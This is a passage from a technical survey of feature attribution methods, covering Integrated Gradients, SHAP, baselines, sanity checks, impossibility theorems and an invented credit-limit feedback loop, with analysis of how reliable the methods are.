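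Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. But they acknowledge that averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, can also satisfy all their axioms, so the axioms don't determine which method to use. The practical argument for Integrated Gradients is that it takes less computation. For the Shapley value, following just one order of the features in a picture of 10,000 pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that SHAP's mixtures of input and baseline are too unlike the training data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that the same objection applies to the half-darkened pictures on the straight line.

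Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the path and the baseline.

### An image classifier with a black baseline

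*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applies Integrated Gradients to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes with more than 80% accuracy. The calculation used a black image as the baseline and 500 steps. As the picture brightened from black to normal, the score for the correct class rose early and then barely changed, so saturation also occurs outside toy examples. To draw a map, the article sums the attributions across each pixel's colour channels, takes the absolute value, and shows large values as bright spots.

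Some of the maps look odd. The one for a goldfinch highlights parts of the green background, and the one for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. The formula gives black pixels zero attribution, whatever the gradients are, because their difference from the black baseline is zero. This is deliberate, since an absent feature should get no credit, but it means the method also treats the whale's black back as absent.

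To see how Integrated Gradients assigns credit, suppose a detector outputs the brightness of a patch on the belly minus the brightness of a patch on the back. In the photograph the belly is white (1) and the back is black (0), so the output is 1. The detector outputs 0 for all three baselines below.

| Baseline | Attribution of the belly | Attribution of the back |
|---|---|---|
| black | 1 | 0 |
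| white | 0 | 1 |
| mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Completeness holds in every row. With a black baseline, the back's share of the credit moves to the belly, and someone who sees the map would conclude that the detector ignores the back. The grey baseline works here only because neither patch is grey.

The article compares several alternatives to a single-colour baseline. A blurred copy of the photograph is an intuitive way to represent missing information, but blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so smooth areas get little attribution. The middle of a large black flank, for example, would still get close to zero. An image of random noise favours no colour, but some of its pixels will happen to match the photograph, and those pixels get no attribution. Averaging the attributions over many random images removes these chance gaps.

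A variant called expected gradients averages over baseline images drawn from the training data, much like SHAP with a population as its baseline. It explains why the network saw a whale by comparing the picture with other pictures instead of with a black image. It also needs more computation before the attributions sum to the correct total. The article does not name a best baseline. For photographs, an average over training images seems a more sensible default than black, because few people who ask why a network saw a whale want a comparison with a black image.

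### Randomising the network

A map that outlines the right animal may still depend little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the trained weights of an image network with random numbers, starting at the output and working down in 17 stages, and comparing the maps before and after. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change completely. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which had no real relation to the images.

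Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps throughout the first test, so they could not help anyone debug a model. The plain gradient passed. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure used. In maps of absolute values, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

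The outline survives because, with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the image. Even random gradients therefore produce a noisy copy of the image. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who looked only at the maps could mistake those from a network trained on shuffled labels for genuine explanations.

Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients had already answered an earlier paper from the same group. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) examined the results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on black backgrounds. Nearly 80% of the pixels are black, so every network, trained or random, gives them an attribution of zero. These shared zeros alone push the rank correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. They got nearly the same figure, 0.424, by multiplying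 the images by random numbers, which suggests that the remaining similarity came from the images. When they restored the signs of the attributions, the correlation on the original measure was zero.

Integrated Gradients scores depend on the trained network, but a common way of drawing them hides this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found a rank correlation close to zero between the scores before and after the last layer of an Inception network was randomized. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that careless pictures can lose the information in the scores, and they recommend separate colours for positive and negative attributions.

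Later work cast doubt on the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images were designed to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise scores very well on one of the main similarity measures, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also showed why a faithful map should change only partly. If a network's lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, randomizing the layers above them cannot make the grass affect the output, so the grass should get a low score both before and after.

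Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which introduces a new attribution method, reports the test but leaves out the measure that Binder and colleagues criticised. Failing the test is good evidence that a method is unsuitable for debugging, provided the measure isn't dominated by pixels that are zero by definition. Passing is only weak evidence that a method is suitable, because random numbers also pass.

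### Removing the highlighted pixels

A more direct test is to remove the pixels with the highest attributions and see how quickly the network's confidence falls. Integrated Gradients did poorly when Binder and colleagues tried this. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, did much better, as did several versions of LRP.

But removing a pixel means replacing it with something, so the test needs its own baseline. Binder and colleagues used patches from a blurred copy. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods with different replacements, including zeros, noise and local averages, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They prove that this happens even for linear models. When pixels are replaced with zeros, Integrated Gradients is among the best possible methods, because setting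 a pixel to zero changes a linear model's output by the pixel's weight times its value, which is exactly what Integrated Gradients attributes to the pixel with a baseline of zeros. When random noise is added instead, the expected change depends only on the weight, and Picard and colleagues find that methods based on the plain gradient do best.

The replacement can also hide differences between methods. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven other methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They measured the area under the confidence curve, which is smaller for better maps. When they blacked out patches, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355. Their network was a transformer, which can skip patches, and when it did so the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. Blacking out patches apparently disrupts the network so much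 that it hardly matters which ones are missing. A poor result on a single removal test is therefore not enough to reject Integrated Gradients.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the attributions of 116 features inside a model with the effects of artificially changing those features. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking down a network's internal activity. For attributions computed on a small neural network, the correlation between a feature's importance and the size of its effect was about 0.28 for both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods were better than chance at finding influential features, but neither reliably predicted the direction of a feature's effect.

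Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, avoided the problem of removal by choosing a system with known equations. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified three-variable model of convection, and derived reference attributions from the equations. The network's forecasts were almost perfect, but its attributions could differ most from the references where its forecasts were best. As in the Bank of England staff test, the mismatch may come from the network rather than the attribution method. Either way, a forecaster can't treat an accurate network's attributions as facts about the weather.

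### SHAP and Integrated Gradients on time-ordered data

Some systems produce a new explanation at every time step, and users may reasonably expect it to stay fairly stable while little is happening. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a metric for this stability in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*. They average the distance between the attributions at neighbouring time steps, which they call drift, and calculate a reliability score as 1 / (1 + drift). A score of 1 means the explanation never changes.

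They compared the methods on recordings of brain activity (EEG), movement data from sensors, and hourly electricity demand in Norway. They used simple networks for the first two and an LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences, for the third.

| Drift between time steps | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.0236 | 0.0121 | 0.0042 |
| Movement | 0.0034 | 0.0114 | 0.0021 |
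| Electricity demand | 0.9486 | 0.8752 | 0.0061 |

SHAP was steadier than Integrated Gradients on the EEG and electricity demand data, but less steady on the movement data. Sengupta and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients as smoother on EEG, which contradicts their own figures. Both methods drifted far more on the electricity demand data, where their reliability scores were only 0.51 and 0.53.

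These results are a weak basis for choosing between the two methods. The random scores had the least drift on all three data sets, so low drift over time can't be a sign of a good explanation. Random scores did very badly when Sengupta and colleagues added noise to the inputs, but they point out that a method that always returned the same numbers would get a perfect score on every part of the metric. One of their other drift values for SHAP is negative, which is impossible for an average distance. A sudden change in the attributions may also be correct, because a faithful explanation has to change if demand starts to depend on a cold spell instead of the time of day.

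### What a viewer can learn from a map

People usually judge an attribution map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows how misleading this can be, using a version of the MNIST digits in which the brightness of the top left corner reveals the answer. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate, and removing the corner confirmed that its accuracy depended heavily on that corner. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network, highlighted the digit and looked like the better explanation.

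The choice of baseline matters here too. The corner is black in pictures of a zero and gets brighter with each digit up to 9. For a picture of a zero, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would attribute nothing to the corner, even though the network uses its blackness to identify the digit. A developer who checked only zeros would miss the shortcut.

Doctors face the same difficulty, but the shortcuts are harder to spot. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The attributions were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions, and were negative inside the spots and positive around the edges. They suggest that retina specialists could use such maps to decide borderline cases and build trust in the network. But Poolpol and colleagues warn that clinicians mainly want to know whether a map matches plausible signs of disease,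 which is different from whether it matches the network's reasons. A map could highlight a lesion by coincidence and make a wrong grade more convincing.

Testing whether maps help or harm requires an experiment with people. One group would see only the network's grades, another would see the grades with maps, and the researchers would count how many of the network's mistakes each group caught. None of the tests described above measured this. A specialist who relies on the maps would especially need to know how often they lead people to accept a wrong grade, and a correlation between two sets of attributions cannot show that.

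## Proofs that attributions can fail to predict how a model behaves

People usually read an attribution as a guide to outputs they have not seen. An applicant who learns that income counted heavily against her will probably infer that a higher income would have helped. A developer who sees that a watermark received no attribution will infer that the network ignores watermarks. Experiments like those in the previous section cannot show whether such inferences are generally safe, because a bad result may come from the network, the baseline or the test. Some researchers have therefore looked for proofs.

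Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that attribution methods with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to small changes in a feature. A second theorem, from May 2026, concerns how retraining a model affects a ranking of features.

### Equal scores and opposite slopes

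The problem already appears in models with a single feature. Consider

f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Both functions return 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, any complete method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, therefore gives x an attribution of 1 at x = 1 for both functions. But if x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.77, because g peaks at about 1.33 when x is 2/3 and has a slope of −2 at x = 1.

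If x were an applicant's savings and the output her credit score, advising her to save a little more would be right for f but wrong for g. Two more functions produce other mismatches.

| Function | Attribution at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 4x − 3x² | 1 | −2 |
| the smaller of 2x and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4x − 4x² | 0 | −4 |

The third function gets the same attribution as the first two, although its output is constant around x = 1. The fourth gets an attribution of zero, although its output changes faster there than any other function's in the table.

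### The theorem for complete and linear methods

Bilodeau and colleagues ask what an attribution reveals about a model's local response, which is how the output behaves when a feature changes by up to some small amount. They turn this question into hypothesis tests for specific tasks. In the recourse task, the user must decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, which matters to anyone seeking a different decision. In the spurious-features task, the user must decide whether the output varies with the feature at all, as when a developer checks whether a model relies on a watermark.

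For the second task, the null hypothesis is that the model is constant in the feature near the input. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects variation when there is some, and its specificity is the probability that it reports none when there is none. Someone who ignores the attributions and reports variation at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Such guessing gives a sum of 1 whatever the percentage, while a perfect test gives 2. By the theorem, no test based only on the attributions can guarantee a sum above 1.

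The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this condition.

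The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution. For example, a model with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0 could output a constant 5 between 0.9 and 1.1. If it outputs 4 at the baseline and a straight segment connects the two parts, the feature's attribution is 1. If it outputs 25 at the baseline instead, the attribution is −20. The behaviour near the input is the same in both cases, so it places no limit on the attribution. If the baseline is a population, the same adjustment works as long as some of its members lie outside the neighbourhood of the input. The construction extends to many features because linearity lets one build a function for each feature and add them up without changing the scores.

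Any given attribution is therefore compatible with both a model that is constant near the input and one that varies there. A test that uses only the attribution must report variation with the same probability for both models. If that probability is 30%, the test is right 30% of the time about the varying model and 70% of the time about the constant one, which is no better than random guessing.

### From possible failures to trained networks

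A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including the worst case. For every model on which a test gives the right answer, there is an equally simple one on which it gives the wrong answer, but training might hardly ever produce that second model. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show how often the test fails in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also repeatedly trained networks to high accuracy on real data, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features, and compared the answers inferred from the scores with the networks' behaviour. For both methods, the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity was close to that of guessing, for instance in the recourse task on wine ratings and the spurious-features task on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Where more than half of the answers were correct, it was because one answer was more common than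 the other, and guessing did just as well.

These results are a better reason for caution than the theorem, because nobody designed the networks to fool the tests. But they do not extend to every use of an attribution, because both tasks concern small changes around the input, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide up the whole difference in output between the input and a baseline that may be far away.

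### Running the model on nearby inputs

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to run the model again. To find out whether the output varies with a feature, one can set that feature to random values within the neighbourhood and see whether the output changes. If the feature has no effect there, no run will show a change, so the specificity is 1. If the output differs in a share p of the neighbourhood, n runs will detect this with probability

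1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, 300 runs find the variation 95% of the time. With p at 0.1%, it takes about 3,000.

The user does not know p, so the proof assumes a limit on how fast the output can change. A bump of a given height then has a minimum width, so p has a minimum value too. Without this limit, for any fixed number of runs, a model could have a bump so narrow that the runs would probably miss it.

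Attributions could still fail to predict a model's behavior if the impossibility theorem assumed a limit on how fast the model's output can change, as the argument for direct evaluation does. In the table above, x and the smaller of 2x and 1 both get an attribution of 1, and neither ever changes faster than 2 per unit. A user who knew this limit and the attribution still could not tell which of the two functions is constant near the input, but could find out by running the model once at x = 0.9.

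SHAP also runs the model many times, but on mixtures of the input and the baseline, which may all lie outside the neighbourhood. Its advantage is that it scores every feature, so the user doesn't have to suspect one in advance. With direct evaluation, the user has to ask a specific question and run the model again for each new one.

The theorem also does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. For f and g the gradient gives 1 and −2, which are the right answers for the recourse task, at least for very small changes. In the previous section, it gave zero to a feature that had raised a network's output from 0 to 1. That is a fault in a method for explaining the difference from a baseline, but the zero correctly describes the effect of a further small change in the feature. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for tracing a language model's outputs to its internal representations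 and weights, is also outside the theorem's scope. It only compares scores with one another, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, and their sum has no meaning. Methods outside the theorem's scope may still predict badly, so they need their own tests.

### What the user has to know about the model

The proof depends on how little the user knows about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from a class of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. It defines an explanation as informative if it lets the user rule out some pattern of predictions for other cases that the prediction alone would have left possible.

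Marginal SHAP is provably uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the tree's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A sufficiently deep tree can put each other case in its own tiny leaf and give it any output without changing the applicant's SHAP values. Explaining a thousand applicants instead of one does not help, because the same construction works for any finite number of explanations.

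SHAP becomes informative once tree depth is limited. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so it cannot fit arbitrary outputs for an unlimited number of cases. In practice this limit may not help much, because a boosted model with 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 600, and 2^600 leaves are far more than any data set could fill.

A limit on how fast the slope can change helps with gradients, and it would also help with the attribution in the one-feature example. An attribution of 1 over a distance of 1 means that the average slope is 1. If the slope changes by at most β per unit, the slope at x = 1 must be at least 1 − β/2. A user who knows that β is below 2 can therefore conclude that a small increase in x will raise the output. The slope of g changes by 6 per unit, so the lower bound is 1 − 3 = −2, which is exactly the slope of g at x = 1.

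Günther and colleagues call an explanation "informative" if it lets users rule out at least one pattern with certainty. An explanation that only makes some patterns much less likely does not qualify, and they leave that kind of evidence to future research. Because ruling out a single pattern is enough, an informative explanation may still be of no use to the person who receives it. They accept uninformative explanations as rough guides for debugging and exploring data. They are concerned with decisions such as loans, where people expect to be able to rely on what they are told.

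### Equally good models with different rankings

So far the model has stayed fixed, but lenders retrain their models. In the copied-feature example, retraining could produce a model that uses only late payments or one that uses only card use. The two models would make identical predictions for everyone in the population, but marginal SHAP would give the whole 0.15 to late payments in the first and to card use in the second.

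Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance. They want a ranking to have three properties. It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do, and stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained. It is complete if it decides every pair without ties, which is unrelated to attributions adding up to a total. (They also describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness, in the sense of adding up, cannot coexist with linearity. This is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

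The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. Researchers call this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first, say late payments.
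2. Because it is stable, it does so for every model.
3. One of the models relies more on card use, and for that model a faithful ranking must put card use first. This contradicts step 2.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Their larger framework has 305 machine-checked theorems and uses 16 axioms, some of which only roughly describe how real models divide credit among features. The core proof is easy because the three requirements nearly contradict each other by definition, since no fixed list can match two models that disagree. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often equally good models disagree.

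Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted tree models on a well-known breast cancer dataset. Two features, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed in 48% of comparisons between models. Correlation alone did not make the order unstable. Mean area and mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order differed in only 2% of comparisons because one is clearly more important. In data on 32,581 LendingClub loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

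They also surveyed 77 public data sets and retrained a model 20 times on each. In 52 of them (68%), at least one pair of correlated features had its order reversed in more than 10% of the models. One such pair is enough for a data set to count, so the 68% is not the share of rankings that are unreliable. Data sets with more features also have more pairs, and the share was 12 out of 34 for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 40 out of 43 for the rest.

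Neural networks have the same problem. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps for electrocardiogram classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The networks were all accurate, but the average correlation between their maps was 0.52. The article relates this to implementation invariance, but that axiom assumes networks with identical outputs, and these were only similar in accuracy, so their maps may have differed because their outputs did.

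### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up complete rankings. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds, averages each feature's importance over all of them, and reports a tie when it cannot tell two features apart. They recommend at least 25 models. That was too few for the worst pair in the breast cancer data, whose order still changed 29.8% of the time, compared with 44.8% for single models. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they presumably had just one average to compare with itself. Their formula suggests that this pair would need about 120 models to reduce the rate to 5%.

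More seriously, the average no longer describes the model in use. If half the models in the copied-feature example rely on late payments and half on card use, each feature's average score is 0.075, the same as under conditional SHAP. In both cases, the scores may suit a researcher but not a rejected applicant, because the lender's model may ignore card use altogether.

Caraker and colleagues nevertheless suggest averaged rankings as a defensible basis for refusal letters. They simulated a lender whose model features included five correlated kinds of income, and found that 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants would get a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. This is uncomfortable, but it does not make any of the letters false. A letter based on an averaged ranking, however, could name a factor that the lender's system never scored, which the commentary on Regulation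 B does not allow. For debugging a particular model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability, which seems better for refusals too.

### What a user can infer about one model

The attributions of 1 for f and g correctly explain why the output is 1 and not 0, because in both functions the change in x from 0 to 1 accounts for the entire difference. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions that define them, and that which of two conflicting methods is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. This is a good defence of the methods, but it does not cover how people use the scores. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses them to predict how a patient would fare if someone treated the highlighted feature.

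A nonzero marginal SHAP value does show that the model's output depends on the feature for at least some combination of the other features, although that combination may never occur in reality. A nonzero Integrated Gradients score likewise shows that the output is sensitive to the feature somewhere on the path from the baseline. But a score of zero does not show that the output is insensitive to the feature. For example, with a baseline of x = 0, the function 4x − 4x² has a score of zero at x = 1, where its slope is −4.

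A nonzero score also doesn't prove that the feature is related to the outcome in the world. Suppose a model estimates people's body weight from a scale reading and the weight of their clothes. It subtracts the clothes' weight from the reading, so that feature gets a nonzero score even if heavy and light people wear equally heavy clothes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and criticises SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods for giving them importance. The score is right about the model, which would be less accurate without the feature, but it would mislead a researcher using it to look for causes or signs of high body weight.

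The newsletter article *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues against what it calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. That is reasonable advice for a developer, who can check what a high score suggests. If a watermark gets a high score, the developer can remove it from the picture and run the network again. A rejected loan applicant cannot work out from the score for savings whether saving more would help. She cannot run the lender's model either, so the lender has to run it for her with a higher savings figure.

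## A credit-limit loop in which every single explanation is correct

Many of the failures in the previous section came from models whose sensitivity to a feature depends on the feature's value. A linear score with one feature doesn't have this problem, so its attributions are exact and also predict how the score will respond to a further change. But if a lender acts on the score and that action changes the next input, correct attributions can still leave out the reason a customer's score collapses.

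### A score, a rule and a shrinking limit

In this invented system, a lender scores its card customers every month with the formula

score = 1 − u

where u is the share of the credit limit that the customer uses. Whenever the score is below 0.65, a rule cuts the limit by 20%. One customer has a limit of $1,000 and spends $400 every month, so she starts at u = 0.40 with a score of 0.60. The cut reduces her limit to $800, and the same $400 is now half of it. The attributions below use a baseline of u = 0.30, which gives a score of 0.70.

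| Month | Limit | u | Score | Attribution to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 2 | $800 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 3 | $640 | 0.625 | 0.375 | −0.325 |
| 4 | $512 | 0.781 | 0.219 | −0.481 |
| 5 | $409.60 | 0.977 | 0.023 | −0.677 |

The example ends here because another cut would bring the limit below what she spends.

Because the score is linear, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the same values in the last column. In month 5 the lender could truthfully tell the customer that her score is 0.677 below the baseline because she uses almost all of her limit. But her spending never changed, and u rose from 0.40 to 0.977 because the lender made four cuts to her limit. None of the five attributions shows this.

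Suppose another customer keeps a limit of $1,000 because the rule does not apply to him, and spends 25% more each month until he reaches $977. His u, scores and attributions match the first customer's in all five months, although he caused the increase in u himself.

The lender could tell these customers apart by treating spending and the limit as separate features and using month 1 as the baseline. The score's entire 0.577 fall since then would be attributed to the limit for the first customer and to spending for the second. But the attribution wouldn't show why the first customer's limit fell, because the scoring formula takes the limit as given and does not contain the rule.

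*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) distinguishes feedback loops by whether a decision changes the person's features, the outcome, or the data developers later use to retrain the model. In the credit-limit loop, the decision changes a feature. The model stays the same, so a developer who checked only the model would find nothing wrong.

The attributions also don't reveal the threshold. A customer who starts at u = 0.34 has a score of 0.66 and stays there indefinitely. One who starts at 0.36 has a score of 0.64, and after four cuts her u is 0.879. Their attributions in month 1 are −0.04 and −0.06, a difference of 0.02.

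The explanations also don't show how much harder it becomes to stop the cuts. To do that, a customer has to bring u down to 0.35. In month 1, the first customer could have done this by spending $350 instead of $400. By month 5, she would have to spend no more than $143.

### Credit card limits in practice

Parts of this loop exist. The CFPB's *New report explores the impact of credit card line decreases on consumers* summarises a study of limit cuts, which card companies made more often during the Great Recession and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The median cut removed about 75% of the credit on the card. Afterwards, the median customer was using 94% of the limit in every group except those with the best credit scores, whose usage rose from 37% to 78%. About 67% of affected customers had no recent late payments on a card. The two invented customers would need to know whether their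 own risk or the lender's internal decision-making had led to the cut, but credit reports did not include that information.

The evidence for a spiral is much weaker. Scores fell around the time of the cuts, but for people without recent late payments the median fall was only 1 to 12 points, and the summary does not report whether lower scores led to further cuts.

Real customers also adjust their spending. Nine months after a cut, the card balances of customers with low scores were still reduced. Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2026), in *More Credit, More Debt*, studied the opposite case, in which American banks raise limits, usually without being asked. The share of the limit that customers carried as debt fell at first but returned to its old level within about six months. If customers responded to cuts in the same way, u would drift back down and the loop would weaken. The example holds spending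 constant, which simplifies the arithmetic but probably makes the outcome worse than it would be in reality.

### Attributing the outcome of the whole loop

The natural reply is that the analyst explained the wrong function. Instead of explaining each month's score, one can explain the score in month 5 as a function of u in month 1. This is called unrolling the loop. Each cut multiplies u by 1.25, and four cuts multiply it by 2.44, so the function is

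final score = 1 − u if u is at most 0.35, and 1 − 2.44 × u if u is higher

The final score falls by 0.677, from 0.70 at the baseline of 0.30 to 0.023 at the customer's 0.40. Integrated Gradients accounts for only 0.172 of this fall. The slope is −1 for the first half of the path and −2.44 for the second, which gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 2.44 = 0.172. The other 0.504 comes from a jump at u = 0.35, where the final score drops from 0.65 to about 0.146. Integrated Gradients leaves this drop out because the score has no gradient at a jump.

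This is consistent with the proof that the attributions sum to the whole difference. In a footnote, Sundararajan and colleagues restrict that result to functions that are continuous everywhere, as ordinary neural networks are, and a rule with a cut-off is discontinuous. An analyst who compared the total with the difference would at least notice that about three quarters of the difference was missing, but using more steps, the usual remedy, would not help.

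*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) fixes this by extending the method to models with jumps, which are common in lending because decision trees produce them. If we replace a jump with a slope and calculate the attribution as the slope gets steeper, then in the limit the whole jump is attributed to the feature whose threshold the path crosses. In the loop, this adds the missing 0.504, so the starting value of u gets the full 0.677.

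SHAP gives the same answer without any repair because it only compares outputs. With one feature, it runs the loop from 0.30 and from 0.40 and attributes the difference in output to the starting u. This is correct, since a customer who had started at 0.30 would have kept her score of 0.70. It also shows how much a small difference in month 1 matters by month 5, which the monthly attributions did not. But it does not show the cuts. A lender would get the same attribution if it had no rule and its scoring formula penalized any u above 0.35 as heavily.

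*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) presents a method that can include the mechanism. It requires a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities affect which, and attributes the prediction to the graph's links instead of to the features. In the loop, spending affects the final score both by directly determining how much of any given limit the customer uses and by determining whether the rule cuts the limit.

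Compare the customer's $400 with a baseline of $300. If the direct route changes first, it lowers the final score by 0.100, and the cuts then lower it by 0.577. If the cuts come first, they lower it by 0.432 and the direct route by 0.244. On average, the direct route accounts for 0.172 and the cuts for 0.504. (These equal the two parts of the Integrated Gradients calculation only because the threshold lies exactly halfway between 0.30 and 0.40.)

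This comes closest to an explanation the customer could use, because it shows that most of the fall came through the lender's cuts. However, an analyst who draws the link from spending to the limit already knows about the rule, so the method can measure the rule's effect but does not discover the rule. The graph also cannot contain cycles, so the analyst must either give each month its own set of quantities or, as here, treat the limit after four months as a single quantity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a complete causal graph, and they describe the one they drew for their own example, a model that predicts survival from health data, as an oversimplification.

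### The model and the rule as players

Another way to include the rule is to treat the model and the rule as the players. Each is either present or absent, and the coalition value is the customer's u in month 5. If the rule is absent, nothing cuts the limit. If the model is absent, the analyst has to supply the score that the rule uses. Two reasonable choices are 0.70, the baseline score, and 0.60, the customer's own score in month 1.

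| Components present | u in month 5, absent score set to 0.70 | u in month 5, absent score set to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| model only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| rule only | 0.40 | 0.977 |
| both | 0.977 | 0.977 |

With 0.70, the rule never applies unless the model is present. Neither component can raise u on its own, so each gets half of the 0.577 increase, or 0.288. With 0.60, the rule applies every month whether or not the model is present, so the rule gets all the increase and the model gets nothing.

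Both results are correct. Setting the absent score to 0.70 measures what the model's judgement of this customer contributed, compared with a harmless score. Setting it to 0.60 measures what updating the score after month 1 contributed. That contribution is zero, because a low score that never changed would have triggered the same four cuts, so freezing the score would not fix the system. But someone who saw only "rule 100%, model 0%" could easily conclude that the model had no part in the outcome.

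The substitute value is less arbitrary when the analyst compares two actual runs. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) applies this idea to the systems American banks use to forecast credit losses. These systems combine loan data, economic scenarios, several models, business assumptions and manual adjustments. When this year's forecast differs from last year's, each of these can be a player, and an absent player is set to last year's version.

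Banks often replace the inputs one at a time and record how the forecast changes at each step. The contributions then depend on the order of replacement, so Mei and Lin recommend the Shapley value instead. The loop with an absent score of 0.70 is an extreme example, because whichever component comes last would get the entire 0.577.

In a mixed run, this year's model may not accept last year's data format, and a manual adjustment may make sense only under the scenario a manager wrote it for. Mei and Lin suggest merging such inputs into one player, though this hides any interaction between them. They consider Integrated Gradients hard to use here because often nothing meaningful lies halfway between two model versions or two sets of loans.

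The number of runs is another obstacle. If both forecasts already exist, ten inputs require 1,022 additional runs of the whole system. Grouping the inputs into five pairs, and averaging only over orders that keep each pair together, reduces this to at most 190. This rule divides the interactions differently, so the contributions may change, and the bank should choose the groups before it sees the results.

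### The Lorenz equations

The loop is artificial, and its jump comes from a rule that somebody wrote. A system can also switch between two kinds of behaviour without any rule or threshold. The Lorenz-63 system, on which Higgs and colleagues tested attribution methods, follows three equations:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Each equation gives one variable's rate of change. With the usual values σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the state circles one of two lobes, one where x is mostly positive and one where it is mostly negative. It crosses between them at irregular intervals, near x = y = 0.

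Attributing a rate of change at one moment explains very little about these crossings. For example, the rate at which y changes is 0 at the baseline of x = 0, y = 0 and z = 20. If x and y are both 0.001, with z still at 20, the rate is 0.001 × 8 − 0.001 = 0.007, with x contributing 0.008 and y contributing −0.001. If x and y are both −0.001, all the signs reverse.

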